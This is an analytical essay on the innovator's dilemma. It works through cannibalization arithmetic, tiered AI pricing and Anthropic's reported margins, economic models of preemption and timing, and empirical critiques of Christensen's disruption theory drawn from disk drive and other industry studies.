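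The entrant has no existing sales to lose. If its tool also costs $10 to provide, every sale at $40 adds $30 to its profit. The same sale adds $30 to the incumbent's profit if the buyer is new, but subtracts $50 if the buyer would otherwise have paid $100. If a fraction s of the cheap tier's buyers would otherwise have paid full price, the incumbent's average gain per sale is $30 − $80 × s, which falls to zero when s reaches 37.5 percent. Two companies with identical products and costs can therefore be right to make opposite decisions about selling to the same customer at $40.

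Christensen and colleagues advise an incumbent to put the new business in a separate division and not to worry about lost sales in the core business until they become a problem. The division's managers can then count each $40 sale as a gain, as the entrant does. But shareholders still lose $50 whenever an existing customer moves over, so the separate division changes who makes the decision without changing the combined profit. The entrant loses its advantage once it has moved far enough upmarket to have its own $100 customers, because it would then take the same kind of loss when it responds to the next cheap product.

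### Keeping the tiers apart

The cheap tier costs $60 less than the main product, so an existing customer trades down if the main product is worth less than $60 more to them. The incumbent therefore has to make the cheap tier bad enough to keep most existing customers away from it, but good enough to compete with the entrant's tool at the same price.

Suppose existing customers value the main product at $20 to $220 a year more than the cheap tier, spread evenly across that range. A fifth of them value the difference at less than $60 and trade down, so the cheap tier makes money. Now suppose the entrant improves, and the incumbent keeps up by making its cheap tier worth $20 a year more to every existing customer. The difference in value then ranges from $0 to $200, and 30 percent of customers trade down, which wipes out the gain from the cheap tier. Unless the incumbent can improve the main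 product just as fast, it has to choose again each time the entrant improves between losing new customers to the entrant and losing margin on existing ones.

Sellers usually separate tiers by limiting features, speed, volume or support. Anthropic uses versions of all four, in the product range that Sacra describes from before November's Fable 5.2:

- **Capability:** Sonnet 5.5, a faster and less capable model, costs $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. Opus 5.5 costs $4 and $20, and Fable 5.1 costs $10 and $50.
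- **Speed:** customers who can wait for their results pay a discounted rate for batch processing.
- **Volume:** an individual subscription costs $20 a month, and versions with larger usage allowances cost $100 or $200.
- **Administration and security:** enterprise accounts offer the controls and data handling that large organisations need, and those customers pay for usage on top of their seats.

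Limiting what the cheap version can do may protect sales of the expensive one less for a general model than for ordinary software. An accounting program can leave payroll out of its cheap version, so a business that needs payroll has to buy the full one. A smaller language model is somewhat worse at nearly everything rather than missing a particular feature, and for many jobs the difference doesn't matter. Customers can also send routine requests to the cheap model and difficult ones to the expensive model. In the break-even condition, x then becomes the share of work that moves to the cheap model, which can be large even if no customer leaves the top tier.

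Limits on volume don't have this weakness, because a heavy user of a general model exceeds the allowance whatever the job is. Administrative controls also work with any model, since a large bank may need them even if it uses the cheapest one. Outsiders cannot yet tell how well any of these limits work. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) point out in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* that Anthropic reports neither the number of tokens it processes nor its revenue and cost per token. Without these figures for each model, nobody outside the company can calculate how much work customers have moved to cheaper models.

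### Running costs and gross margins

Both break-even conditions depend on unit cost, and each use of an AI product adds to the provider's costs. Another hour of use costs the maker of an ordinary program very little, but a language model needs new computation for every answer. In an analysis of Anthropic's pricing, PitchBook (2026) explains that a computer can process a whole prompt in one pass but has to read the entire model from memory again for each token of the reply. Providers spread this cost by handling many requests together, so the cost per token depends on how busy the machines are. Without better hardware or busier machines, a price cut reduces the provider's gross margin.

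This makes a flat price risky. Suppose one in five buyers of the $40 tier uses it so heavily that they cost $60 a year to serve, while the others cost $10. The average cost is then $20, and the share of existing customers who can safely trade down falls from 30 percent to about 17 percent. A seller can control this risk by limiting usage or charging for it, which is one reason for the move away from seat pricing.

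In company accounts, the contrast between software and AI is less simple than this suggests. The table below uses the annual reports of Adobe and Salesforce, two large sellers of subscription software, and figures from Anthropic's prospectus reported in Kahn, Sacra and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Cost of revenue is the direct cost of serving customers.

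| Company and period | Revenue | Costs subtracted | Share of revenue left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adobe, fiscal 2024 | $21.5 billion | Cost of revenue | 89% |
| Salesforce, year to January 2025 | $37.9 billion | Cost of revenue | 77% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | Cost of revenue | 85% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | All computing and infrastructure | 45% |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | All computing and infrastructure | 42% |

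Anthropic's gross margin, if only the cost of serving customers is counted, falls between those of the two software companies. Palazzolo uses the same figure in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. This margin is also very new. The cost of revenue rose 135 percent in a year while revenue grew to fourteen times its earlier level, which implies a margin of only about 12 percent in the first half of 2025.

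The rows for all computing include the cost of developing new models, so they are not gross margins. PitchBook's early estimate of 44 percent for the second quarter was much closer to this broader measure than to the 85 percent, and its warning about margins below 35 percent should be read with that in mind. Anthropic reports revenue per dollar of computing, which it calls compute efficiency. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) shows this figure rising from about 0.7 in the last quarter of 2025 to 2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Sacra puts it at 1.72 for the third quarter.

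The costs that matter for pricing are those that change when a customer arrives or leaves. Training the next model costs the same either way, so the cost of serving customers is the better guide. But in the long run, a developer that charged little more than that cost could not pay to train its next model. An entrant that offers someone else's open-weight model doesn't have to pay for that training.

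Even the cost of serving a customer can change quickly. Strauss and O'Reilly note that Anthropic contracts for computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and compare it to an airline that pays for its planes whether or not the seats are full. Suppose the incumbent in the example has already paid for idle capacity. A new customer at $40 then costs nothing extra to serve, and the incumbent needs 1.5 new customers per existing one to justify the cut. If its capacity is full and it has to buy more at short notice, serving each new customer might cost $35. That leaves $5 from each new customer, so the incumbent needs twelve per existing one.

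In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic bought computing at the expensive end of this range, spending $5 billion on short-term computing at prices well above those in its long-term contracts. Its computing costs rose 77 percent while revenue rose 47 percent, and an operating profit of $974 million turned into a loss of $567 million. A $2 billion charge for matching employees' charitable donations also contributed to the loss.

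High gross margins make a defensive price cut easier to justify and a cheap tier harder to justify. If the main product in the example cost $10 to provide, the price cut would make sense only if the incumbent expected to lose at least 67 percent of its customers without it, down from 75 percent. But the incumbent would lose more profit on each customer who traded down, so the cheap tier would make sense only if no more than 25 percent did, down from 30 percent. If the main product cost $50, the incumbent could not profitably match a $40 price, but a cheap tier would still make sense with up to 75 percent of customers trading down. By this measure, Adobe has more to lose from offering a cheap tier than a company with thin margins does.

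Companies that build tools on rented models have a different problem, because they pay the model maker's margin as well as its costs. At a gross margin of 85 percent, Anthropic spends about $15 to provide tokens that it sells to a tool builder for $100. If Anthropic sells a competing tool, it can make money at a price where the tool builder cannot.

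## Other reasons incumbents wait, and how much each explains

The calculations for price cuts and cheap tiers assume that incumbents wait mainly because they would lose sales of the old product. According to economic theory, incumbents also have a reason to move first, and the disk drive records are detailed enough to compare the two incentives. Incumbents may also wait because of how they set budgets, because the new technology is still immature, or because they have a reputation to lose.

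### Replacing old profits and keeping rivals out

Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that a firm gains less from a new product if it replaces one the firm already profits from, which economists call the replacement effect. Suppose an incumbent's old product will earn $100 million over its remaining life, and a new product would earn $160 million but make the old one worthless. The incumbent gains only $60 million by introducing the new product, while an entrant gains the full $160 million. If the new product costs $90 million to develop, the entrant will develop it and the incumbent won't.

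This comparison assumes that the old profit is safe if the incumbent does nothing. In 1982, Richard Gilbert and David Newbery considered the case in which a rival will introduce the new product if the incumbent doesn't. Suppose the two firms would then compete, with the incumbent earning $40 million and the rival $50 million. The incumbent would gain $120 million ($160 million − $40 million) by introducing the product first, while the rival would gain only $50 million. The incumbent has more at stake because competition lowers the total profit from $160 million to $90 million. It therefore has a reason to preempt the rival by acting first.

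Gilbert and Newbery argue that even a monopolist who is inefficient at research has an incentive to outspend more efficient rivals, according to *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*. In the example, the incumbent would still come out ahead if it had to spend $100 million on a product that the rival could develop for $45 million.

Gilbert and Newbery's model is deterministic. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* observes that in such models a firm with a tiny lead can keep its rival out and still act as a monopolist. *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* (Reinganum, 1984) models a race in which success is uncertain and reaches the opposite conclusion. The incumbent invests less than the challenger, so it wins the patent less than half the time.

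In an uncertain race, by contrast, both firms may fail, and then the incumbent keeps its old profit. Suppose again that the new product takes the whole market and earns $160 million. Extra research raises a firm's chance of winning by 10 percentage points. Half of that increase comes from cases the rival would otherwise have won, and half from cases neither firm would have won.

- The entrant gains 10% × $160 million = $16 million.
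- The incumbent gains 5% × $160 million + 5% × $60 million = $11 million.

The result changes if the new product would only split the market, as in the Gilbert and Newbery example. The incumbent then gains 5% × $120 million + 5% × $60 million = $9 million, and the entrant gains 10% × $50 million = $5 million. In this arithmetic, uncertainty favours the entrant when the new product is good enough to take over the whole market.

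Where many companies already sell cheap AI tools, an incumbent has less reason to move first, because it cannot keep rivals out and so has no monopoly to defend. If it would earn $40 million by keeping its old product and $50 million by replacing it with an AI one, switching gains it only $10 million, which may not cover the cost of development.

### Measuring the forces in disk drives

*Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami, 2017) measured these forces using data on disk drive makers from 1981 to 1998. Cannibalization explained at least 57 percent of the gap in innovation between incumbents and entrants. Incumbents lagged even though they had strong reasons to preempt rivals and could adopt the new technology more cheaply than entrants.

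Igami's 2013 working paper, also titled *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, describes the method in detail. Its data come from a trade publication that recorded the world's disk drive makers every year. Over five generations of drives, only about half of the incumbents made the next generation, and those that did were about two years behind the entrants. Igami's main analysis covers the change from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives because both competed for the same desktop computers.

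The analysis has three steps:

1. Igami used prices and sales to estimate how readily buyers replaced one size of drive with the other. This indicates how many old sales a new drive would take.
2. Igami then worked out what each drive must have cost to make, assuming that firms chose their output to maximise profit. Together with the first step, this gives a firm's yearly profit for any number of competitors, and so shows how much it would gain from keeping others out.
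3. Finally, Igami modelled the firms' yearly decisions. An incumbent could leave the industry, carry on with the old drive, or pay a one-off cost to add the new one. A potential entrant could pay to enter or give up. Igami looked for the costs that made the model's decisions match the real ones most closely.

The estimated one-off cost was 1.99 for incumbents and 4.60 for entrants, in the model's units. But the entrants' cost included setting up a business, which they could later sell for 4.00. The remaining 0.60 may be closer to the cost of the innovation itself. If so, entrants were better at innovating but had to pay more to start.

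Igami then reran the model with one force removed at a time. The gap in the table is the difference between the percentages of entrants and incumbents that had adopted the new drive, averaged over the first half of the period.

| Version of the model | What changes | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | Nothing | 10.32 |
| No cannibalization | Each incumbent becomes two independent firms, one selling old drives and one free to launch new ones | 5.27 |
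| No preemption | Firms ignore their own effect on how many rivals adopt | 16.45 |
| No cost advantage | Incumbents and entrants pay the same one-off cost | 51.73 |

Removing cannibalization closed about half of the gap in this early version, compared with at least 57 percent in the published article. The effects don't add up to 100 percent because removing either of the other two forces widens the gap. Without their cost advantage, incumbents would have lagged five times as far behind.

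In the model, the effect of preemption is also visible around 1988. An incumbent's yearly chance of adopting the new drive peaked at 37 percent that year, when demand was about to take off, then fell to 1 percent. By then about a dozen firms were making 3.5-inch drives, and one more could not expect to recover its costs. Seagate, which had cancelled its 3.5-inch drive in 1985, began shipping one in early 1988.

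Igami's estimates assume that every firm correctly foresaw how demand and production costs would develop, but Seagate cancelled its drive after cutting its sales forecast. The model cannot separate such forecasting mistakes from high adoption costs. The working paper also gives no margins of error for the one-off costs.

Cannibalization probably explains less of the delay when an entrant starts with people who were not buying from the incumbent. Igami treated the two drive sizes as rivals for the same desktop computers, where a new drive would replace many old sales. In Christensen's account, though, the first 3.5-inch drives went mainly into portable computers, so cannibalization would have been weaker at first.

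### Budgets that follow existing customers

Christensen and Joseph Bower gave an organisational explanation in 1996. A large company funds the projects its current customers want, so a small, uncertain market gets nothing even if the company has the technology. Senior executives don't have to reject the new market themselves. When existing customers show little interest and the sales forecast falls, as happened with Seagate's 3.5-inch drive, the managers who choose which proposals to send upwards back something else.

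Incumbents wait partly because new markets often start too small to meet their growth targets. A company with $2 billion in sales needs $200 million of new revenue to grow by 10 percent. It could win every customer in a $50 million market and still miss that target, while a startup with $5 million in sales could double them by winning a tenth of the same market. Chandrasekaran, Tellis and James (2021), in *Ensuring Market Entry or Survival During Disruptive Technology Innovation*, report that incumbents often wait to commit resources until a new market is large enough to be profitable. They also warn managers not to underestimate how fast it can grow through "leapfroggers", customers who adopt the new technology without having used the old one, especially in developing countries.

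Uncertainty makes incumbents more likely to wait, because a manager's interests differ from the company's. Suppose one project has a 90 percent chance of earning $20 million from existing customers, and another has a 25 percent chance of earning $100 million in a new market. The first is worth $18 million on average and the second $25 million, so a company that can fund many such projects should choose the second. But the second project has a 75 percent chance of failing, and a manager who proposes it may not get another chance if it does.

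If incumbents wait because their budgets follow customers, rather than because they fear cannibalization, they will be late even when the new product takes none of their existing sales, and quick when their own customers ask for the new product. Two episodes in Christensen's history of disk drives fit this prediction. Conner moved quickly into 2.5-inch drives, although notebook makers who bought them would presumably buy fewer of its 3.5-inch drives. Incumbents then lost almost all of the market for 1.8-inch drives, though these mostly went into heart monitors and so threatened few of their existing sales.

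These cases are inconclusive. Prairietek was already selling a 2.5-inch drive when Conner responded, so Conner would have lost sales of its older drives anyway. The 1.8-inch market may have been too small to be worth an incumbent's attention, in which case waiting was a sensible decision rather than a failure of budgeting.

Igami suggests that much of what researchers had attributed to organisational inertia could be an effect of cannibalisation. The two are hard to separate in practice. A committee that rejects a cheap product because of its low margin may be following a bad budgeting habit, or it may have correctly worked out that the product would replace more profitable sales. The success of a separate division, Christensen's usual remedy, would fit either explanation, because the division gives the new product its own budget and also frees its managers from worrying about old sales.

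### When waiting pays

An incumbent may also wait because the new technology isn't good enough yet. *Disruptive Timing*, a paper in *Management Science*, models this as a game between two firms. An entrant chooses when to enter the market with a new technology, and the incumbent then chooses when, if ever, to switch to it. Each firm pays a fixed cost to adopt the technology.

The technologies improve in two ways. General progress, such as cheaper computer chips, helps every firm that uses a technology, including one that starts late. Learning from experience helps only the firm that is already selling it. An incumbent that waits gets the general progress for free but misses the learning, and in the model it never makes up the difference. After it switches, the market divides as follows:

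entrant's share = 1 / (1 + e^(−L/β))

L is the entrant's lead, which equals its yearly learning multiplied by the incumbent's delay in years, and β measures how much customers' tastes differ. If β is 1 and the entrant's learning is worth 0.5 a year, an incumbent that switches immediately keeps half the market. One that waits a year keeps 38 percent, and one that waits four years keeps 12 percent.

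Waiting can still be the better choice. If the incumbent's old product would earn $100 million this year and its own version of the new technology would earn $30 million, switching now would cost it $70 million this year in return for a larger share of a market that may take years to become profitable. Future profits also count for less than present ones, and the fixed cost of switching is easier to bear later. The incumbent should switch once the old product's profits have fallen far enough and the new technology has matured.

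The model produces five kinds of disruption, depending on what each firm does:

| Outcome | Entrant | Incumbent | Entrant's market share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Enters immediately | Never switches | Rises towards 100% |
| Postponed | Waits, then enters | Never switches | Rises towards 100% |
| Passing | Enters immediately | Switches later | Rises, then stays constant |
| Phased | Waits, then enters | Switches later still | Rises, then stays constant |
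| Partial | Enters immediately | Switches immediately | Constant from the start |

Perfect disruption is the familiar story. In passing, phased and partial disruption, the new technology replaces the old one, but the incumbent survives beside the entrant. The paper also describes a false alarm, pretend disruption, in which the entrant gains some customers and the incumbent doesn't respond, but the old product keeps improving faster than the new one and the entrant eventually loses everything.

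A new technology that improves slowly can be more dangerous to an incumbent than one that improves quickly, because while it remains inferior, the incumbent gets better at the old technology and switching becomes less attractive each year. An entrant can exploit this by arriving late. Cloudflare, which delivers website content quickly around the world, entered the market more than ten years after its software-based approach became well known. By then Akamai, the incumbent, had built a global network around specialised hardware. The paper argues that Akamai might have chosen software if the threat had come earlier, though it's impossible to tell whether Cloudflare delayed on purpose.

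When a new technology improves quickly, entering late gives the incumbent a better chance to switch to it, so entrants do better to enter early and build a lead. The cost of a given level of AI capability has been falling severalfold each year, which suggests that many AI markets fit this case. For these markets, the model implies that a delayed response is more likely, provided that switching isn't too expensive. If it is, the incumbent may never respond.

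The paper uses Google and OpenAI to illustrate passing disruption. Google invented the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, in 2017, but held back from fully moving its search engine to AI after ChatGPT appeared. According to the paper, switching immediately would have cost Google tens or hundreds of billions of dollars in profit, so limiting the switch was arguably rational while the technology was immature and expensive. Google also had the knowledge and money to switch later. The paper therefore considers it too early to call Google a victim of perfect disruption, since perfect and passing disruption look the same while they are happening.

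This makes the fourth question of the four-part test, whether the incumbent gave ground, harder to answer. An incumbent that gives up ground early may have accepted a temporary loss, but companies can also excuse almost any delay by saying "we are waiting for the right moment." One useful sign is whether the company keeps investing in its ability to switch, because one that is waiting deliberately should want to be ready.

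Incumbents can sometimes sell both the old and the new technology. Chandrasekaran and colleagues argue that the two can coexist for a long time, and that a company can sometimes avoid disruption by serving customers who use both. The main conclusions of *Disruptive Timing* still hold in a version of its model where the incumbent sells both at once.

### Reputation and the cost of mistakes

An established company may wait because it risks losing customers' trust as well as sales. Robinhood, a stockbroker founded in 2013, charged its customers no commission and earned money from trading firms that paid to carry out their orders. *Disruptive Timing* notes that accepting such payments conflicted with the image of acting in their clients' best interest that older brokers such as Charles Schwab had built over many years. The older brokers would also lose their commissions. Schwab adopted commission-free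 trading anyway, so concern for its reputation did not keep it out of the market.

AI tools raise the problem in a different form because they make mistakes. In *Autonomy and Innovation*, Thompson (2026) argues that incentives will limit incumbents and favour startups in the long run. Thompson starts from computer security, where defenders must above all avoid breaking anything, while attackers have no such worry. According to the summary in Stratechery, Thompson's newsletter, the same difference explains why startups consistently defeat incumbents and why AI will take over the economy more slowly than people think.

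Entrants don't consistently succeed, since 109 of the 129 firms that entered the disk drive industry failed. But incumbents still have a reason to wait, because they have more revenue to lose if a new product fails publicly. Suppose, for illustration, that an incumbent earns $80 a year from each of 100,000 customers, and a startup earns $30 from each of 1,000. Either company could add an AI feature that would bring in $100,000 a year even if it failed, but a bad public failure would drive away 5 percent of existing customers. That would lose the incumbent $400,000 a year and the startup $1,500. The incumbent should therefore release the feature only if the chance of such a failure is below 25 percent, while the startup would come out ahead even if failure were certain.

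This kind of delay should end once the feature is reliable enough, whereas the fear of cannibalization continues even if the new product works perfectly. An incumbent can also shorten the delay by testing the feature on a small group of customers or selling it under another name.

Legal liability can have a similar effect. Suppose a serious error has a 1 percent chance of leading to a $10 million claim. An incumbent that can pay the whole claim has an expected cost of $100,000, which would cancel the gain from the feature. A startup with only $2 million cannot lose more than that, so its expected cost is $20,000. But a bank that could lose $10 million through a supplier's mistake has good reason to choose a supplier able to pay, and may accept a higher price or a later release.

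## How well the theory has held up outside AI

Most of the evidence so far comes from disk drives and steel, the industries Christensen relied on most. He wrote in 1997 that no other industry had ever changed as quickly and relentlessly as disk drives. A theory that fits such an unusual industry may not fit others, and several researchers have since checked whether it does.

### The 77 cases

The broadest check of the theory is a 2015 article in MIT Sloan Management Review by Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh. Earlier statistical studies had failed to confirm the theory, and Christensen had replied that their measures were too crude and that careful study of individual cases would support him. King and Baatartogtokh therefore took 77 cases from *The Innovator's Dilemma* and *The Innovator's Solution* and consulted people who knew the history of each one.

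They surveyed and interviewed 79 experts, with at least one for every case. More than half were academics, and the rest were authors of book-length histories, financial analysts and people who had worked in the industries. The interviewers did not mention disruptive innovation until the end, so that the experts would not fit their answers to it. King and Baatartogtokh had drawn four elements from Christensen's writing, and they turned the experts' answers into a yes or no for each:

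| Element of the theory | Cases where experts confirmed it | Cases where they did not |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbents were already improving their products | 53 | 24 (31%) |
| The improvements overshot customers' needs | 17 | 60 (78%) |
| Incumbents were able to respond | 47 | 30 (39%) |
| Incumbents floundered, meaning that they lost significant market share | 48 | 29 (38%) |
| All four | 7 (9%) | 70 (91%) |

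The cases that fit the theory well include Amazon, Intuit's QuickBooks accounting program, and Salesforce, which sells online software for managing customer relationships. One professor said managers at the older software companies had overlooked the threat from Salesforce.

The experts doubted the other cases for different reasons. Christensen and Raynor had written that large meatpackers disrupted local slaughterhouses in the 1880s, but local butchers had used the same tools for decades and were not improving. Computer animation replaced hand drawing because drawing cost too much, not because its quality exceeded what audiences wanted. When asked whether surgery had exceeded patients' needs before keyhole procedures arrived, a doctor questioned what that would mean: "too little risk of death?"

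Some incumbents could not have responded. American airlines were not free to compete on price until 1978, and post offices had little control over their prices and working practices when email arrived. Others did not need to respond, because the new product helped them or served different customers. Department stores, for example, coexisted with catalogue sales.

King and Baatartogtokh suggest other reasons so many incumbents struggled. In at least 40 percent of the cases, larger operations had become cheaper to run, so fewer companies could survive, whether old or new. In at least 30 percent, a new opportunity attracted many entrants. If 5 incumbents and 95 entrants each have the same chance of finding the best business model, an entrant will find it 95 percent of the time, even if no incumbent makes a mistake.

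They also emphasise legacy costs, old commitments a company cannot escape. American steelmakers had agreed to expensive pensions and health care while trade barriers protected them, and could not afford them once the barriers fell. This complicates the account of steel in *The Innovator's Solution*, which is based on margins. Both explanations may be true, since a mill with heavy pension costs has even more reason to drop a low-margin product.

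### How far to trust the count

The study's most obvious weakness is that it has barely more experts than cases. Juan Pablo Vázquez Sampere, a business professor, raised this the following year in a debate in the same journal, to which Bienenstock and Zuckerman also contributed. He also objected that the theory has more than four elements and that more than 40 articles had already tested it.

Most of the judgments therefore depend on a single person. King and Baatartogtokh reply that a few random errors would not change the overall result, and arithmetic supports them. Suppose all 77 cases had all four elements and the experts judged each element correctly 90 percent of the time. About 50 cases, or 66 percent (0.9 to the fourth power), would still have matched. To produce only seven matches, the experts would have had to be right only about 55 percent of the time. King and Baatartogtokh also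 counted an element as present when experts on the same case disagreed, which favoured the theory.

An error in the questions would matter more, because it would affect every case in the same direction. The survey asked whether products had improved faster than "most customers could absorb". A low-end foothold needs only some overserved customers, so an expert could truthfully answer no about a market where an entrant had plenty of room. But Christensen and Raynor had made the stronger claim themselves, writing that improvement almost always outruns what customers in any given tier can use.

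The headline figure depends largely on overshoot. The experts rejected that condition in 60 cases, which left at most 17 that could have met all four. Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, proposed a different count in *Disrupting the Theory of Disruption*, published on Digitopoly. He uses the first condition to choose cases, because the theory is about well-run companies that serve their customers, and this leaves 53. He considers overshoot a side issue, so he would ignore it and count how many of the 53 incumbents suffered a blow they never recovered from.

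The published totals are not precise enough to settle whether Gans's version is right. They imply only that between 24 and 48 of the 53 incumbents (45 to 91 percent) floundered, and floundering is a weaker condition than the one his version requires. Gans still accepts that Christensen's cases do not fully support the theory.

Baatartogtokh replied in a comment on the post that overshoot cannot be a side issue, because Christensen uses it to explain why incumbents leave part of the market open. The disagreement is partly about how strictly to define overshoot. In Adner's model, an entrant with a large enough price advantage can win customers who would still enjoy a better product, and animation fits that description. But if overshoot only means that some buyers prefer to save money, almost every market has it, and it no longer helps predict which incumbents are in danger.

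Martin Bienenstock, a lawyer who also wrote for the debate, called the 9 percent figure "meaningless". In his view, Christensen offered a way to recognise which inferior products are likely to take an industry leader's customers, and never set out to explain every reason why successful companies decline. This is a fair objection to using 9 percent as a measure of how often the theory works. The figure also cannot show how common disruption is in the wider economy, because Christensen and Raynor chose the cases. But they chose them as examples of the theory, so the low number of matches is still surprising.

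### Predictions made in advance

If the theory is mainly useful for identifying products that threaten incumbents early on, its forecasts are a better test than its explanations of past cases. King and Baatartogtokh describe two forecasts that failed.

In 1995, Bower and Christensen warned that disk drive companies were ignoring the 1.8-inch drive, as they had ignored earlier small drives. Gary Marks, a marketing executive at Conner, publicly disagreed. Bower and Christensen replied that he was making "exactly the mistake we warn against." Entrants dominated 1.8-inch sales at the time, but the drive never reached the main market. By 2015, the industry was selling mostly 2.5-inch and 3.5-inch drives, and nobody still made the 1.8-inch size.

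In 2003, Christensen and Raynor predicted that ultrasound would disrupt X-rays and other radiation imaging. Instead, radiation imaging improved, magnetic resonance imaging followed, and ultrasound kept its foothold in specialised uses such as pregnancy scans but did not move upmarket. The head of medical imaging at a large American hospital saw "no chance" of ultrasound taking over in the foreseeable future.

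Christensen also predicted in 2007 that the iPhone would not succeed. According to King's *The Theory of Disruptive Innovation* (2017), he later decided that it was disruptive, but to personal computers rather than to other phones. The later reading may be correct, but anyone who can choose the incumbent after seeing the result can make almost any successful product fit the theory.

A start-up that relied on the theory fared worse. It had designed a camera as thin as a credit card and hoped the large camera makers would ignore it. An established company noticed, released a better product and drove the start-up from the market. Christensen had co-written a teaching case about the start-up.

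These examples don't give a success rate, because King and Baatartogtokh did not collect every forecast that Christensen made.

### Did the disk drive incumbents really lose?

Jill Lepore, a Harvard historian, challenged Christensen's original evidence in a 2014 *New Yorker* article. Seagate, which Christensen presents as a victim of the 3.5-inch drive, doubled its sales in 1989–90, and most of the entrants he celebrated have since disappeared, according to the summary in Electronic Design's *Lepore challenges 'The Innovator's Dilemma,' Christensen responds*. Lepore also argued that Christensen's account of steel neglects the industry's labour disputes, and that his sources are "often dubious and his logic questionable", as WGBH's *Disrupt This* (2020) reports.

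Lepore's *A Note about Sources* (2014) also covers excavators, another of Christensen's cases, in which hydraulic machines replaced cable-operated ones. Bucyrus, an old maker of cable-operated machines, was still in business in 2010, when Caterpillar agreed to buy it for $8.6 billion. By then it mainly supplied mining equipment.

Christensen agreed with Lepore that people overuse the word "disruption", but called her article "a criminal act of dishonesty", according to Business Insider's *Clayton Christensen*. Electronic Design notes that his answer did not discuss the disk drives. The consultancy Deloitte published a longer defence, *Of waves and ripples*, which describes Lepore's article as the latest attempt to discredit the theory rather than improve it. The journalist Will Oremus made a more balanced point, quoted in EdSurge's *Disputing the Theory Behind Disruptive Innovation* (2014).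 He wrote that Lepore and Christensen had both chosen convenient examples, which could neither prove nor disprove the theory.

Seagate's history is consistent with parts of both Christensen's and Lepore's accounts. Seagate was late with the 3.5-inch drive, and a disk drive expert told King and Baatartogtokh that it lost the industry lead for a time as a result. The same expert said that Seagate and its rivals usually responded well to such threats. Christensen described one generation of drives, while Lepore considered the company's whole history.

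Statistics on the whole industry avoid the problem of choosing examples. In *Incumbent Entry into New Market Niches* (2002), King and Tucci followed all 174 organisations that made hard disk drives between 1976 and 1995. They tested whether experienced firms were less likely to start making the next size of drive, as they should have been if success with existing customers makes a company overlook new ones. They measured experience by past sales, giving more weight to recent years.

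The opposite was true. A firm with one standard deviation more experience than another had about 85 percent higher odds of entering the next market in a given year. King and Tucci then estimated how many drives firms would have sold if they had made the other choice. These are their averages for the 5.25-inch generation:

| | Estimated sales if they entered | Estimated sales if they stayed out |
|---|---|---|
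| Firms that entered | 87,000 drives | 6,000 drives |
| Firms that stayed out | 18,000 drives | 3,000 drives |

Firms that entered were right to do so, at least by this measure. The firms that stayed out might also have sold more by entering, but King and Tucci warn against concluding that they made a mistake. Entry costs money, and each firm would have sold less if every firm had entered. The figures also count drives sold rather than profits, so they don't show how much of a firm's existing business the new drives replaced.

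Eight of the ten largest disk drive makers in 1995 had started with an earlier size of drive, five of them with 14-inch drives. This seems to conflict with Christensen's finding that only IBM survived of the 17 firms in the industry in 1976, though some of the five may have started making 14-inch drives after that year. King and Tucci consider Conner, one of the other two companies, an entrant in name only because the computer maker Compaq financed it and bought 70 percent of its output for several years.

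King and Tucci believe their findings add to Christensen's rather than contradict them, since he asked why the very top firms lost their lead and they looked at incumbents in general. They found no significant evidence that the top five firms were slower to enter, but the sample was small. They also compared incumbents with each other, while Igami compared incumbents with entrants and found that incumbents lagged. Both findings can be right, because incumbents may be slower than entrants as a group even though the most experienced incumbents are the quickest among them.

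### How often attacks from below succeed

In *Demystifying Disruption*, Sood and Tellis (2011) studied how often a worse product defeats a better one. They listed all 36 technologies that companies had ever sold in seven markets: lighting, data transfer, computer memory, printers, monitors, music recording and painkillers. The list includes failures, which a collection of success stories would leave out.

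Sood and Tellis call it a "lower attack" when a new technology enters with worse performance than the best existing one on the main measure, such as the resolution of a monitor. If its performance later overtakes the older technology's, they count a technology disruption. A firm disruption happens when a company selling the new technology gains a larger market share than the leading company that sells the old one. The 2010 working paper by Sood and Tellis gives the detailed results:

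| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| Technologies that caused no disruption of either kind | 45% |
| Lower attacks that came from incumbents | 53% |
| Lower attacks that were cheaper than the dominant technology at entry | 12% |
| Technology disruptions caused by an entrant with a lower attack | 8% |
| Firm disruptions caused by an entrant with a lower attack | 25% |

The familiar case of a newcomer toppling the leader with a worse product therefore accounts for a quarter of the firm disruptions and very few of the technology disruptions. In a statistical model that controlled for price and other factors, being an entrant reduced the chance of disrupting the leading firm, and so did entering with a technology that performed worse than the dominant one. Christensen was right about price, since technologies that were cheaper at entry were more likely to disrupt. Sood and Tellis add in a 2014 summary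 of the research that price mattered less than quality.

These percentages are based on small numbers. About 22 percent of the 36 technologies, or eight, caused a firm disruption, so a quarter of the disruptions is two. The working paper's other percentages imply that five of the eight began as lower attacks and that incumbents introduced three of those five. By raw count, lower attacks produced most of the firm disruptions, even though, according to the model, they made disruption less likely. The model has to separate the effects of several factors using only eight disruptions, so its estimate could easily change with a few more cases.

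Sood and Tellis's definition of a technology also limits how well their study tests Christensen's theory. They count a technology as new only if it uses a different scientific principle. All magnetic storage is therefore one technology, so the change from 14-inch to 8-inch disk drives, Christensen's main example, does not count. A new business model, such as discount retailing, does not count either. Their study is strong evidence against the claim that inferior technologies usually win, but weaker evidence about cheaper versions of the same technology.

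Christensen's complaint about blunt measures therefore applies somewhat to Sood and Tellis, but much less to King and Tucci, who studied the same industry as Christensen and divided it into the same drive sizes.

### What a new case has to show

Sood and Tellis also repeat an older criticism, that the theory is circular. If people call a technology disruptive only after it has disrupted something, the claim that disruptive technologies defeat incumbents cannot be false. King reports that Christensen defends the theory by arguing that historical cases are the only proper test. But a historian who already knows which company won can usually find a neglected market and a complacent manager that fit the theory.

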